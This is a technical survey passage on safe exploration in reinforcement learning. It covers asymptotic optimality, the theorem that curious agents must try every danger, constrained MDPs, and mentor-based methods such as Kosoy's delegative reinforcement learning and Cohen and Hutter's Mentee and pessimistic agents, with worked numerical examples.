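The standard example of an agent that relies on its prior is AIXI, an idealised agent defined by Hutter. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. A program's length depends on the programming language, and the theory gives no reason to treat one language as the right one. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter constructed priors of this type that make AIXI misbehave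 drastically. One of these priors makes an AIXI with a finite lifetime indifferent between all its actions. A year later, Leike and colleagues summarised the result as showing that a sufficiently bad prior can keep the agent following any policy, however poor, that yields some reward.

### Judging the agent from where it stands

Lattimore and Hutter studied a weaker goal than low regret. At each step, let V be the discounted future reward the agent can expect under its own policy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let V* be the most that any policy could expect from the same history. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* for a class of environments if, in every environment of the class,

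V* − V → 0 as t → ∞.

It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of these gaps over the first t steps goes to zero. A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time. Both definitions start from the agent's own history, so they count an agent in Hell, where V and V* are both 0, as optimal.

Many agents cannot achieve even this goal if the environment could be any computable one. Lattimore and Hutter proved that if the discount function is computable, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. In their example, the action "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down", because each such run loses reward. A second environment is identical up to that point but gives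 a reward of 1 per step once the agent has chosen "down" for long enough. The agent never finds this out, and its expected future reward stays at least 1/4 below what it could get.

Random exploration solves the problem. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores ever more rarely but never stops, because the sum of 1/t has no limit. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, refined this idea in an agent called Inq. At every step, Inq considers "expeditions" of each length m, which are plans from which it expects to learn the most about its environment. It takes the next action of an expedition with a probability proportional to the expected gain in information, up to a limit of 1/(m²(m+1)). Inq's prior has finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of exploring falls to zero. Inq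 is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including random ones, as long as it doesn't become more and more far-sighted.

### When the agent can recover

An agent that does as well as possible from where it stands has low regret only if it stands somewhere good. Leike and colleagues made this precise with a condition they call *recoverability*. Imagine one agent that follows the optimal policy π* from the beginning, and another that follows the worst possible policy for t − 1 steps and then switches to π*. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their prospects vanishes as t grows:

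max over policies π of | E[V* at step t after following π*] − E[V* at step t after following π] | → 0.

In the two-button world, this difference is 1 from the second step on, and it never shrinks.

Leike and colleagues prove that an agent's regret is sublinear under three conditions. The environment must be recoverable, the agent must be asymptotically optimal (the expected gap V* − V goes to zero), and the discount function must be well behaved (always positive, never increasing, and with an effective horizon that grows more slowly than t). Regret here is undiscounted and compares the agent with the policy that would have been best from the first step, a demanding standard that traps make unattainable. In the proof, asymptotic optimality means the agent gets nearly the best future reward available from its current position, and recoverability means this position is nearly as good as the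 one the optimal policy would have reached. The discount conditions then guarantee that a small gap in discounted future reward translates into a small average loss per step.

They also showed that if Thompson sampling draws a new environment after each effective horizon, the expected gap shrinks to zero for any countable class of environments that contains the true one. Its regret is therefore sublinear in recoverable environments, but the theorem gives no rate, so a designer can't use it to work out how long the agent must run before its average regret is small.

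Recoverability also requires that the share of future reward lost while recovering from a mistake shrink over time. Suppose a mistake leads to ten steps without reward in an environment that otherwise gives a reward of 1 per step. With the usual discount γⁿ and γ = 0.99, the agent loses 9.6% of all discounted future reward, whether the mistake happens at step 100 or at step one million. An MDP where such a mistake is possible fails the condition even if it is communicating. Leike and colleagues therefore suggest discount functions under which the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. If the weight of step t is e^(−√t)/√t, the same mistake loses about 5% at step 10,000 and 0.5% at step one million, and communicating MDPs with finitely many states become recoverable.

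However, low regret doesn't imply strong asymptotic optimality. For example, suppose one arm of a bandit always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and an agent pulls the bad arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In 100,000 steps it pulls the bad arm 17 times, so its regret is 17. But the gap V* − V is at least 1 − γ at each of those steps, so the gap never converges to zero.

Leike and colleagues also warn that, in environments without recoverability, an asymptotically optimal agent gets no credit for avoiding traps and even has to explore all of them, "because they might contain hidden treasure".

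### Why a curious agent has to try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020; revised 2021) turned this warning into a theorem. The theorem relies on the *No Heaven* assumption that, in the true environment, no course of action ever brings the agent permanently close to the maximum reward. Formally, the upper limit of V stays below 1. The agent may still receive a reward of 1 on infinitely many single steps.

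Suppose a strongly asymptotically optimal robot gets a reward of 0.9 per step in a workshop and passes an unmarked lever every day. It has pulled the lever nine times and gained nothing. A second environment could behave exactly like the real one until the tenth pull, then give a reward of 1 at every step. This environment is easy to program, so it is computable, and the robot must do well in every computable environment. If the robot never pulls the lever again, its experience is the same in both environments, and in the second it falls about 0.1 per step short of the optimum forever. That would contradict its optimality, so it must pull the lever a tenth time. The same argument applies to every later pull.

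If the workshop gave a reward of 1 per step, the robot would gain nothing from the lever and could leave it alone. The No Heaven assumption excludes this case. Cohen and colleagues note that the asymptotically optimal agents known so far, including Inq, try everything even without the assumption.

Their "Try Everything" lemma generalises the lever example to longer plans. A plan here means following a computable, deterministic policy for m consecutive steps, starting from a kind of situation that keeps recurring and that a program could recognise. For any m, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent carries out every such plan infinitely often with probability 1. The proof extends the lever argument by induction on m.

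Some of these plans lead to disaster. Cohen and colleagues call an event *accessible infinitely often* if some plan of this kind causes it with probability at least some fixed ε > 0 each time. By the lemma, the agent will make infinitely many separate attempts. The probability that the event has not happened after n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. If each pull of the lever has a 1% chance of wrecking the robot, the robot survives 100 pulls with probability 37% and 1,000 pulls with probability 0.004%. This proves the theorem that, with probability 1, every event either happens or stops being accessible.

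A similar result holds for weakly optimal agents, but only for dangers that come up in a positive share of all steps. If the robot passes the lever only at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, it can ignore the lever and still be weakly optimal, but not strongly optimal.

The theorem applies to agents that run indefinitely and, like the definition of asymptotic optimality, gives little information about what happens by any particular step. For example, an agent that pulls the lever with probability 1/t at step t does so about 14 times in a million steps. If each pull has a 1% chance of wrecking the agent, it has a 13% chance of being wrecked in that time. A designer who plans to switch the agent off after a million steps might accept that risk.

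Cohen and colleagues regard their result as more serious than the familiar one about regret, because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than sublinear regret. This comparison isn't strictly correct, since the agent in the bandit with 17 bad pulls has low regret and still fails the strong definition. But their broader point holds. In a world with traps, no agent can guarantee sublinear regret. An agent can guarantee asymptotic optimality, but only by taking every standing risk.

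### From "event" to "destroyed or incapacitated"

The title of the 2020 paper comes from applying the theorem to the event "the agent gets destroyed". Cohen and colleagues call the agent *incapacitated* if this event becomes inaccessible. But the theorem applies equally to other events, such as "the agent wins a game of chess". Whether it is bad news depends on how well the words "destroyed" and "incapacitated" fit.

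Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined. They mention some possible definitions, for example that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. They concede that every simple definition has exceptions, such as an agent that has arranged for a copy of itself to carry on elsewhere. The theorem holds for all events, so readers can substitute whatever definition they prefer.

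"Incapacitated" is harder to defend. Cohen and colleagues argue that a person or an autopilot would have to lose a huge amount of ability to be unable to reach destruction, and they point out that even a pen gives a patient in a mental hospital the means of self-destruction. Their definition partly supports this, because destruction is inaccessible only if no plan, including one that aims at destruction, has a fixed chance of bringing it about. A robot that fences off a shredder can still climb over the fence, so ordinary carefulness doesn't make destruction inaccessible.

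There are exceptions, however, such as a chess program, which can't destroy itself and loses nothing by that, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. The same could be true of a robot arm whose designers bolted it to the floor and locked away its power supply. The definition also counts a danger as inaccessible if its probability shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Suppose the robot strengthens itself after every accident it survives, so that the nth attempt at any dangerous plan destroys it with probability 1/(n+1)². No fixed ε then exists, and the robot has a one in two chance of surviving all its attempts with its other abilities intact. Cohen and colleagues write that destruction could become inaccessible for "esoteric reasons" that have nothing to do with real incapacity. The theorem establishes that an agent of this kind won't leave a lasting danger alone forever, which is a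 narrower claim than its title suggests.

It also depends on the agent having to do well in every computable environment. An agent that could rule out the environment with treasure behind the tenth pull would have no reason to pull the lever again. A Bayesian agent such as AIXI doesn't rule it out but may stop exploring because it considers that environment too unlikely to be worth testing. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which action 0 always pays 1/2, while action 1 pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a prior probability of 1/2 that this step never comes, and γ is 0.9. At the start, a single try of action 1 raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, so the agent should explore. If it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the reward will never come rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455,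 less than the 0.5 from staying with action 0.

Such an agent isn't asymptotically optimal. If action 1 starts to give reward at step 200, the agent never finds out and loses half the available reward from then on. Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable, given the consequences of the alternative.

### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

Researchers have restored useful guarantees by assuming that the agent can recover from errors, starts with some knowledge of what is safe, or gets help from someone.

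Communicating MDPs, resets, and the condition from Leike and colleagues all make errors recoverable. Kosoy objects that assuming this is unacceptable for a spaceship or in surgery, unless a simulation captures everything that matters about the real situation. Some authors who work with episodes don't assume a reset between them. They judge each episode from wherever the previous one left the agent, so an agent that enters a trap early can still have sublinear regret by their definition.

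Cohen and colleagues list several methods for safe exploration that use prior knowledge. Some choose the policy with the highest reward in the worst plausible case, or penalise variation in the reward. Others allow only actions from which the agent can probably return, or which probably lead to states similar to familiar ones. These methods can keep an agent out of traps, but they depend heavily on what it already knows and can't identify which risk is worth taking. With the two unmarked buttons, the worst case is Hell for both and neither offers a way back, so a cautious agent would press the safe button forever and have a regret of about T/2.

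In *conservative bandits*, the learner's total reward must not fall below a fixed percentage of what a known baseline policy would have earned, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*. If the baseline always gives a reward of 0.5 and the percentage is 90%, the learner can pull an arm that gives no reward once for every nine pulls of the baseline. Because a bandit has no states, this rule limits the reward lost to exploring but does not address traps.

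Liu and colleagues proved a stronger result for *constrained MDPs*, in which every action has a cost as well as a reward. The agent acts in K episodes of H steps each and has to keep the expected total cost of an episode at or below a limit τ. It knows the S states, the A actions and one *strictly safe* policy, whose expected cost c₀ is below τ, but not the rewards, the costs or the transition probabilities. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, follows the safe policy until it has enough data to show that there is room below the limit. In each later episode, it considers only policies whose cost is within the limit on pessimistic estimates, and picks the one with the highest reward on optimistic estimates.

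With probability at least 1 − δ, no episode's policy has an expected cost above the limit, and regret against the best policy that respects the limit is of order

H³/(τ − c₀) · √(S³AK),

leaving out logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with K. Earlier algorithms for unknown transitions reached the same √K rate, but their total violation of the limit could also grow like √K. If the agent knows only that a strictly safe policy exists and what it costs, a second algorithm keeps the total violation below a constant that doesn't depend on K.

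"Zero violation" refers to expected cost, so the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a crash costs 1, nothing else costs anything, and τ is 0.01. A policy that crashes in 1% of episodes stays within the limit, but over 10,000 episodes it crashes about 100 times. The designer can't set τ to zero, because costs are never negative and the safe policy must cost strictly less than τ. The algorithm needs that margin to explore, which it does by trying unfamiliar actions with a probability low enough to keep the expected cost within the limit. It also needs a fresh start after every episode. The guarantee therefore limits how often disasters happen when the run can continue after each one, and it doesn't apply to a single run that could end in a trap.

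The bound is also large. With H = 10, S = 5, A = 2 and a margin τ − c₀ of 0.5, it exceeds the total available reward for about the first 26 million episodes, even without constants and logarithmic factors.

Kosoy argues that assuming prior knowledge is reasonable when people can already do the task, because they have that knowledge. The difficulty is transferring it to the algorithm. Designers could write it down as a formal specification, but much of what people know is complex and partly intuitive, so Kosoy prefers to let the agent ask a person while it acts. In the two-button world, one answer supplies the missing bit. Cohen and colleagues take the same approach in the 2020 paper with an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell later proved that, without further assumptions, even an agent with a mentor can't ask rarely and still be sure of avoiding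 catastrophe.

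## Handing over risky choices: Kosoy's delegation bound, 2019

Programs that ask a teacher for help existed before any theorem about them. Clouse (1996) studied the "ask for help" setting in *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, which is usually cited from a 1997 technical report of the same title. According to García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a learner that asks for help carries out the teacher's action as if it had chosen that action itself, then updates its policy with the reward that follows.

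Clouse used two rules for when to ask. Under the first, the learner asks on a fixed percentage of steps, spread evenly over training. Under the second, it asks when its estimates of the future reward from each action are nearly equal, on the theory that it is then unsure what to do. García and Fernández point out that this second rule works badly in mazes, where a wrong turn is easy to reverse and all actions have similar values. Suppose the exit is 20 steps away and gives a reward of 1, with γ = 0.99. The right move is worth 0.818 and a step backwards 0.802, so a learner that asks whenever the difference is below 0.05 would ask here even if its estimates were perfect. The rule can also fail to make the learner ask near a trap, because a learner that wrongly believes one button is far better than the other will press it without asking.

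Kosoy uses a different test, in which the agent asks for help unless it is confident that the mentor might have taken the same action. An earlier version of the theory, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credits Clouse with a similar setting and notes that the literature had few theoretical results. In that version, only the mentor knew the rewards, and the proof required the optimal action to be the mentor's most likely choice. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017) let the agent see the rewards and made much weaker assumptions about the mentor. The 2019 paper gives the resulting bound with all its factors written out.

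### What the agent knows and what the mentor must do

The agent starts with a list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis pairs an MDP with a mentor policy, so it specifies where actions lead and how likely the mentor is to take each action in each state. The states, the actions and the reward of each state are the same in every hypothesis. The agent therefore knows the reward in Heaven, but not which action leads there. At any step it can delegate to the mentor instead of acting itself.

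Kosoy defines a safe action by letting the discount factor γ approach 1. Let V(s, γ) be the highest normalised reward the agent can expect from state s, and V⁰(s) its limit. An action is safe in s if the agent can take it, act optimally afterwards, and still expect V⁰(s) in the limit. The 50-step corridor to Heaven is safe because its value, γ⁵⁰, approaches 1, but the side door is not safe. An action can also be safe if its risk is unavoidable. If every possible operation on a patient could end in disaster, the one with the best long-run prospects is still safe under this definition.

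A mentor is *ε-sane* for an MDP if two conditions hold in every state:

- Every action the mentor might take is safe.
- The mentor takes some long-run optimal action with probability greater than ε, where "long-run optimal" means optimal for every γ close enough to 1.

Such a mentor can perform poorly. Suppose a robot has four actions. Two wreck it, one leads to a reward of 1 per step, and one leads to 0.2. A mentor who takes the good action 11% of the time and the mediocre one 89% of the time is 0.1-sane, but earns only 0.288 per step. An agent that always delegates earns the same. Kosoy's agent can approach a reward of 1 per step, because it learns from the mentor which actions are safe and from the environment which safe action gives the highest reward.

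A mentor who picks at random among harmless actions is ε-sane for any ε below one divided by the number of actions. If every hypothesis includes this random mentor, Kosoy's agent never delegates, because it has nothing to learn from the mentor. It finds the best action by trying the actions itself.

The mentor does limit what the agent can discover, because if the agent knows that the mentor never takes an action, it treats that action as dangerous, however good the action is. The second condition ensures that the best action is never one of these.

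### The algorithm

The algorithm is a form of posterior sampling with a safety check before each action. It gives each hypothesis an initial probability of 1/N and divides time into intervals of τ steps.

1. At the start of an interval, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities.
2. At each step, it looks up the action that is optimal under the drawn hypothesis. Where several actions are optimal, it uses one that the hypothetical mentor takes with probability greater than ε.
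3. If the mentor has a positive probability of taking this action under every surviving hypothesis, the agent takes it. Otherwise the agent delegates.
4. The agent updates the probabilities using the state that follows and, if it delegated, the mentor's action. It then permanently drops every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.
5. If it has dropped the drawn hypothesis before the interval is over, it takes any action that passes the check in step 3 until the interval ends, and delegates when there is none.

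In the two-button world, the agent has two hypotheses. The mentor always presses the left button in World L and the right button in World R. If the agent draws World L, it wants to press left, but the mentor would never do that in World R, so the agent delegates. The mentor then presses the correct button, which rules out one of the worlds, and the agent has no further reason to ask.

The check keeps the agent from taking unsafe actions as long as it hasn't discarded the true hypothesis. Under that condition, the agent acts by itself only when the real mentor's policy gives the action a positive probability. A sane mentor's policy gives positive probability only to safe actions, so the agent doesn't need to know why an action is safe.

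When the agent drops unlikely hypotheses, it may drop the true one, and nothing in the algorithm then protects it from traps. Averaged over the N hypotheses, the probability of this is at most η(N − 1), or 0.9% for ten hypotheses and η = 0.001. Kosoy accepts this possibility so that the agent can take calculated risks. If the agent never dropped a hypothesis, one with a probability of one in a billion could keep it asking the mentor about an action it is almost certain is safe.

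The check also depends on whether a probability is exactly zero or just very small. Suppose the mentor's hand slips once in a million presses, and both hypotheses include this. Under World R, the mentor now has a positive probability of pressing left. An agent that has drawn World L will therefore press left without asking, and if the two worlds are equally likely, it ends up in Hell half the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since a mentor who might press the wrong button isn't sane. But people do make slips, and in this example even a one-in-a-million chance of a slip leaves the agent with no protection.

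### Why the agent seldom asks

The agent delegates only when it will learn something from the mentor's choice. When it delegates in step 3, the mentor has a chance greater than ε of taking the proposed action under the drawn hypothesis, but no chance under some other surviving hypothesis. Both hypotheses have a probability of at least η. If the mentor takes the action, the agent can rule out the second hypothesis. If the mentor does something else, the drawn hypothesis becomes somewhat less likely relative to the second.

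The agent delegates in step 5 only if, for each action, there is at least one surviving hypothesis under which the mentor could never take it. Any action the mentor takes therefore eliminates at least one hypothesis.

Kosoy turns this into a limit on the number of delegations by measuring the agent's uncertainty as entropy. With N equally likely hypotheses, the entropy is ln N, and it can't fall below zero. For ε below one divided by the number of actions, each delegation lowers it on average by at least

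η · ln(1 + ε(1 − ε)^(1/ε − 1)),

which is about 0.038η for ε = 0.1. The expected number of delegations is therefore at most ln N divided by this amount. With ten hypotheses and η = 0.001, the limit is about 60,600, however long the agent runs.

If the agent drops the true hypothesis, its probabilities are no longer correct. To handle this, Kosoy first analyses an imaginary environment that reveals the true hypothesis whenever the agent is about to drop it. In this environment the agent never takes an unsafe action, and the limit on delegations holds exactly. The real environment behaves differently only in runs where the agent drops the true hypothesis, and the proof adds the probability of such runs at the end. The theorem for the real environment therefore limits the probability of a large number of delegations, not their expected number.

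### The theorem

For a suitable constant C, Theorem 1 bounds the agent's normalised regret, averaged over the N hypotheses, by

C · ( ηN + t̄/τ + √((1−γ)·τ·ln N / η) + (1−γ)·τ·ln N·(1/ε + A) / η² ),

where A is the number of actions and t̄ measures how much an ordinary mistake costs. Regret here compares the agent with the optimal policy in separate runs.

Formally, t for one MDP is the largest rate at which the value V(s, γ) of any state changes as γ approaches 1, and t̄ is the average of t over the hypotheses. In the corridor example, the value at the entrance is γ⁵⁰, which changes at a rate of at most 50, so t is 50, the number of rewards the agent loses by going that way. In the two-button worlds, Heaven and Hell have constant values of 1 and 0, and Start has the value γ, so t is 1. The diameter of these worlds is infinite, so Kosoy's bound can apply to MDPs with traps where a bound based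 on the diameter gives no guarantee.

Each term in the bound has a separate cause:

- ηN comes from the chance that the agent drops the true hypothesis, after which it could lose everything.
- t̄/τ comes from the ends of intervals, where a safe but imperfect policy may leave the agent up to about t̄ rewards behind. There are about 1/((1−γ)τ) intervals in an effective horizon.
- The square root is the cost of following wrong hypotheses. An interval in which the agent does worse than it would have done with the true hypothesis also gives it evidence, and it has only ln N of uncertainty to remove.
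- The last term covers intervals with delegations. The proof counts each of them as a complete loss. It needs an extra factor of 1/η because the agent may draw the true hypothesis with a probability as low as η.

A smaller η makes the agent safer but leads to more delegations and slower learning. Longer intervals give a drawn policy more time to work but make each spoiled interval more expensive. To find the best compromise, ignore everything except γ and set η = x and τ = 1/x. The first two terms are then proportional to x and the last to (1−γ)/x³. They balance at x = (1−γ)^(1/4), where the square root is of the same order. Corollary 1 uses these rates and states that, once γ is close enough to 1, regret under *every* hypothesis is at most

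C · Ξ · (1−γ)^(1/4), with Ξ = (N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t̄ + 1))^(1/4).

The number of delegations grows like (1−γ)^(−1/4), except with a small probability of the same order as the regret bound. For an effective horizon of H = 1/(1−γ) steps, total regret is of order H^(3/4) and the agent delegates about H^(1/4) times, both sublinear in H. The agent has to know γ in advance to set η and τ, so a designer can't start it without a planned horizon and let the guarantee improve as it runs.

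### What the bound is worth in numbers

Take ten hypotheses, four actions, ε = 0.1 and t̄ = 10, which are modest values for a real task. Then

Ξ⁴ = 10⁶ × 2.303 × 14 × 11 ≈ 3.5 × 10⁸,

and Ξ is about 137. Kosoy doesn't specify the constant C. If it is 1, a normalised regret below 0.1 requires (1−γ)^(1/4) to be below 0.1/137, which means an effective horizon of about 3.5 × 10¹² steps. At one decision per second, that is 112,000 years.

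| Effective horizon | Regret bound, any hypothesis | η | Interval length τ | Limit on expected delegations, average over hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 × 10⁸ | 1 | 0.01 | 110 | 6,060 |
| 3.5 × 10¹² | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,100 | 60,600 |
| 3.5 × 10¹⁶ | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 11,000 | 606,000 |

The delegation column uses the imaginary environment's limit, which contains no unspecified constant. In the middle row, the agent asks for help on average at most once in about 58 million steps. The guarantee keeps demands on the mentor's time very low but ensures very little about reward. In the top row, the regret bound is no better than the trivial one.

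Setting C to 1 is probably too low. If the constant in Theorem 1 is 1, three of its four terms are about equal at these settings, so the constant in the corollary is about 3, and the horizon would have to be about 80 times longer.

The required horizon is long mainly because it grows like N⁶ · ln N, where N is the number of hypotheses. With two hypotheses and the other values unchanged, it is 68 million steps. Twenty unknown yes-or-no facts about the environment produce about a million hypotheses, which raises the horizon to about 3 × 10⁴³ steps. Requiring low regret only on average over the hypotheses divides the horizon by N⁴, which reduces the 3.5 × 10¹² steps to 355 million. The mentor's skill matters less. If the mentor takes the best action once in a thousand times instead of once in ten, the horizon grows by a factor of 72.

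The algorithm may do far better than the bound, as it does in the two-button world. The analysis treats the hypotheses as an unstructured list, so it can't account for the possibility that twenty questions might settle twenty separate unknowns. Kosoy expects that other bounds are possible, for example in terms of the numbers of states and actions, but leaves them to future work. Kosoy also reports no experiments with the algorithm.

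Another problem with the list is the theorem's assumption of realizability, which requires the list to contain the truth about both the environment and the mentor. One of the N hypotheses must give the correct probability of every action the mentor might take in every state, and those probabilities must not change when the mentor gets tired or learns something. Plaut and colleagues object that computing the agent's probabilities is intractable without strong assumptions, such as the finite list.

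### Mentors who can be corrupted or can't stop a disaster

The 2017 version of the theory also covers *corrupt* states, in which neither the mentor nor the reward signal is reliable any longer, for example because somebody has tampered with the reward. *More precise regret bound for DRL* (2018) states the assumption this requires, which is that every action the mentor might take in an uncorrupted state leads with certainty to another uncorrupted state. The agent then avoids corrupt states the same way it avoids traps, by doing only what the mentor might do. It never has to recognise corruption, which would be hard in a state where its information is false.

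*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* also extends learnability to countably infinite lists of hypotheses. Regret under each hypothesis still goes to zero as γ approaches 1, but no single rate holds for all hypotheses. The paper states that its requirements are unrealistic for people, and that the model is unsuitable for an AI meant to prevent a catastrophe because the mentor must already be able to avoid every catastrophe without help.

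A follow-up in November 2017 relaxed this last requirement. It divides the uncorrupted states into safe ones and dangerous ones, where a catastrophe may strike at any step until someone removes the cause. In a dangerous state the mentor may lose long-run value at a small rate δ per step. In safe states the mentor must still be perfectly safe. If m is the expected time the optimal policy needs to remove the danger, regret is of order

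δ · m^(1/4) · (1−γ)^(−3/4),

provided that δ is much larger than 1−γ and m is much smaller than the effective horizon. With an effective horizon of 10¹² steps, δ = 10⁻¹⁰ and m = 10, this is about 0.18 before constants. Left alone, the danger would be expected to strike about 100 times over that horizon.

In one example, an agent can succeed where its mentor almost certainly fails. Someone must enter the right code of n binary digits to remove a danger, and every step carries a 1/n⁵ risk of catastrophe. Confirming a wrong code also causes the catastrophe. The mentor recognises the right code when it is on the display, but otherwise types and deletes digits at random. For n = 30, this takes on the order of a billion steps, each with a risk of about one in 24 million, so the mentor has almost no chance of finishing. The agent has a finite list of candidate codes, so it can type one in directly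 and let the mentor decide whether to confirm it.

The proof shows that the agent's probability of catastrophe falls to zero as n grows, but only at the rate n^(−1/4). Leaving out constants, the bound is 0.43 at n = 30 and 0.1 at n = 10,000. The result therefore describes what is possible in the limit. It does show that an agent can be much more capable than its mentor while taking only actions the mentor would approve, if judging a plan is easier for the mentor than finding one.

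### Asking for a trial run

An agent can also ask for help without having anyone choose its actions. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019), the learner can request *rollouts*, which are trial runs of a policy it specifies. In the two-button world, it could request a trial of "press left" and see where that leads before pressing anything itself.

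Their algorithm requests rollouts only when necessary. In a large class of multichain MDPs, what they call its active regret is O(√T) after T steps, and the rollouts it requests contain only O(log T) transitions in total. For a million steps, √T is 1,000 and ln T is about 14. The corresponding expressions for Kosoy's agent are T^(3/4), or about 32,000, and T^(1/4), or about 32. These figures omit constants, which in Kosoy's case are large enough to make the bound vacuous at a million steps. Maillard and colleagues also tested their algorithm on small grid worlds, where it did better than UCRL and R-Max, another standard algorithm that explores by optimism.

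According to Plaut and colleagues, the √T bound contains a quantity γ* that depends on the particular MDP, so two environments with the same number of states can have very different guarantees.

Rollouts and delegation also require different things from the helper. Kosoy's mentor needs good judgement, because the mentor's actions have real consequences and the agent infers from them what is safe. Whoever provides a rollout needs no judgement about the task, but must have somewhere to try a possibly disastrous policy safely, such as a simulator that is accurate about the states that matter. For the spaceships and operations Kosoy has in mind, a person who can do the job may be easier to find than such a simulator.

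In 2025, Plaut and colleagues knew of no other papers that used outside help to prove a regret guarantee for reward in multichain MDPs. They also wrote that both bounds grow linearly with the number of states. However, Kosoy states the theorem in terms of the number of hypotheses, not the number of states. The practical difficulty is similar, since more states usually mean more possibilities to distinguish.

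## Acting on the worst plausible case: Cohen and Hutter, 2020–2024

Few real tasks fit Kosoy's finite list of MDPs, because the effect of an action can depend on events long past. Cohen, Hutter and others make weaker assumptions. They let the environment depend on the whole history and allow an infinite list of hypotheses, as long as its entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In exchange, most of their theorems describe only what happens in the limit.

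### Mentee asks when it expects to learn

After proving that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything, Cohen and colleagues proposed an alternative called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor. Mentee has a prior over all environments whose probabilities a program can compute, and another over a countable set of policies the mentor might follow. When it acts by itself, it maximizes expected discounted reward under its current beliefs.

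Mentee decides when to ask by estimating how much the mentor's actions would change its beliefs. It measures the change as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its beliefs afterwards and its beliefs before. Take a button that pays with an unknown probability, where every value is equally likely at first. The first press is worth 0.19 nats on average (a nat is about 1.44 bits). After 100 presses, half of them successful, one more is worth about 0.005. If V(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps under the mentor, its probability of asking is

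Σ over m ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ k < m of 1/(m²(m+1)) · min(1, (η/m) · V(m, k)),

where the designer chooses η. The terms for earlier steps keep the probability up for a while, which gives the mentor a real chance to act for m steps in a row. Some lessons need that long.

If Mentee's effective horizon stays bounded, two results hold with probability 1. The probability of asking goes to zero, and in the limit Mentee's expected future reward is at least what the mentor would get from the same position. The first result holds, as with Inq, because the priors have finite entropy, so Mentee has only a finite amount to learn. Once the mentor has nothing left to teach, Mentee can predict how well the mentor's policy and its own would do, and it picks the better one.

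None of this keeps Mentee out of traps. Suppose it considers World L and World R equally likely, and thinks the mentor is equally likely to always press left or always press right. One step under the mentor would settle both questions, a gain of 1.39 nats of information. With η = 1, the formula gives a 58% probability of asking at Start. A larger η can't raise this above 64%, because at the first step there are no earlier steps to add. When Mentee doesn't ask, it picks the wrong button half the time, so it has at least an 18% chance of ending up in Hell. The theorem still holds there, since the mentor would do no better from Hell. Cohen and colleagues say that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that poor generalisation could destroy Mentee while it acts on its own beliefs.

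They tested Mentee on a 10×10 grid with walls, traps and reward dispensers. Each dispenser is at least five moves from the start and gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 at each step. Each cell holds a trap with probability 0.2, and a trap gives −30 per step forever, so one step in it cancels 40 steps at a dispenser. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and more than three agents that explore by themselves: Inq, Thompson sampling and BayesExp, which explores whenever it expects to learn enough. Mentee asked for help on 6.7% of steps, give or take 2.5 percentage points.

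The three rival agents fell into traps while exploring, but they had no mentor to tell them where the traps were. The experiment therefore shows that help from someone who knows the traps is valuable, but not that information gain is a good rule for deciding when to ask. A comparison with an agent that asks at random on 6.7% of steps would have tested that rule.

### An agent that plans for the worst

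Mentee averages over its hypotheses, so a small probability of disaster may not deter it. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, replaced the average with a minimum. At each step, their agent does the following:

1. It ranks its models of the environment by current probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a fraction β of its belief.
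2. For every policy, it finds the lowest value that any of these models predicts. The policy with the highest such minimum is its plan, and that minimum, Y, is its *pessimistic value*.
3. It draws one environment and one mentor policy at random from its beliefs and computes X, the value of that mentor policy in that environment.
4. It draws a positive random number Z, for example uniformly between 0 and 2. If X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0, it asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the first action of its plan.

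Suppose four models have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, and β is 0.95. The agent keeps the first three. A bold policy has a value of 0.9 in the first two and 0.1 in the third, while a careful policy has a value of 0.5 in all three. The agent plans to follow the careful policy because its worst-case value, Y = 0.5, is higher. If the drawn pair gives a value of 0.8, which is 0.3 above Y, the agent asks the mentor if Z is below 0.3, which has probability 0.15. With β = 0.85, the agent would keep only the first two models and choose the bold policy.

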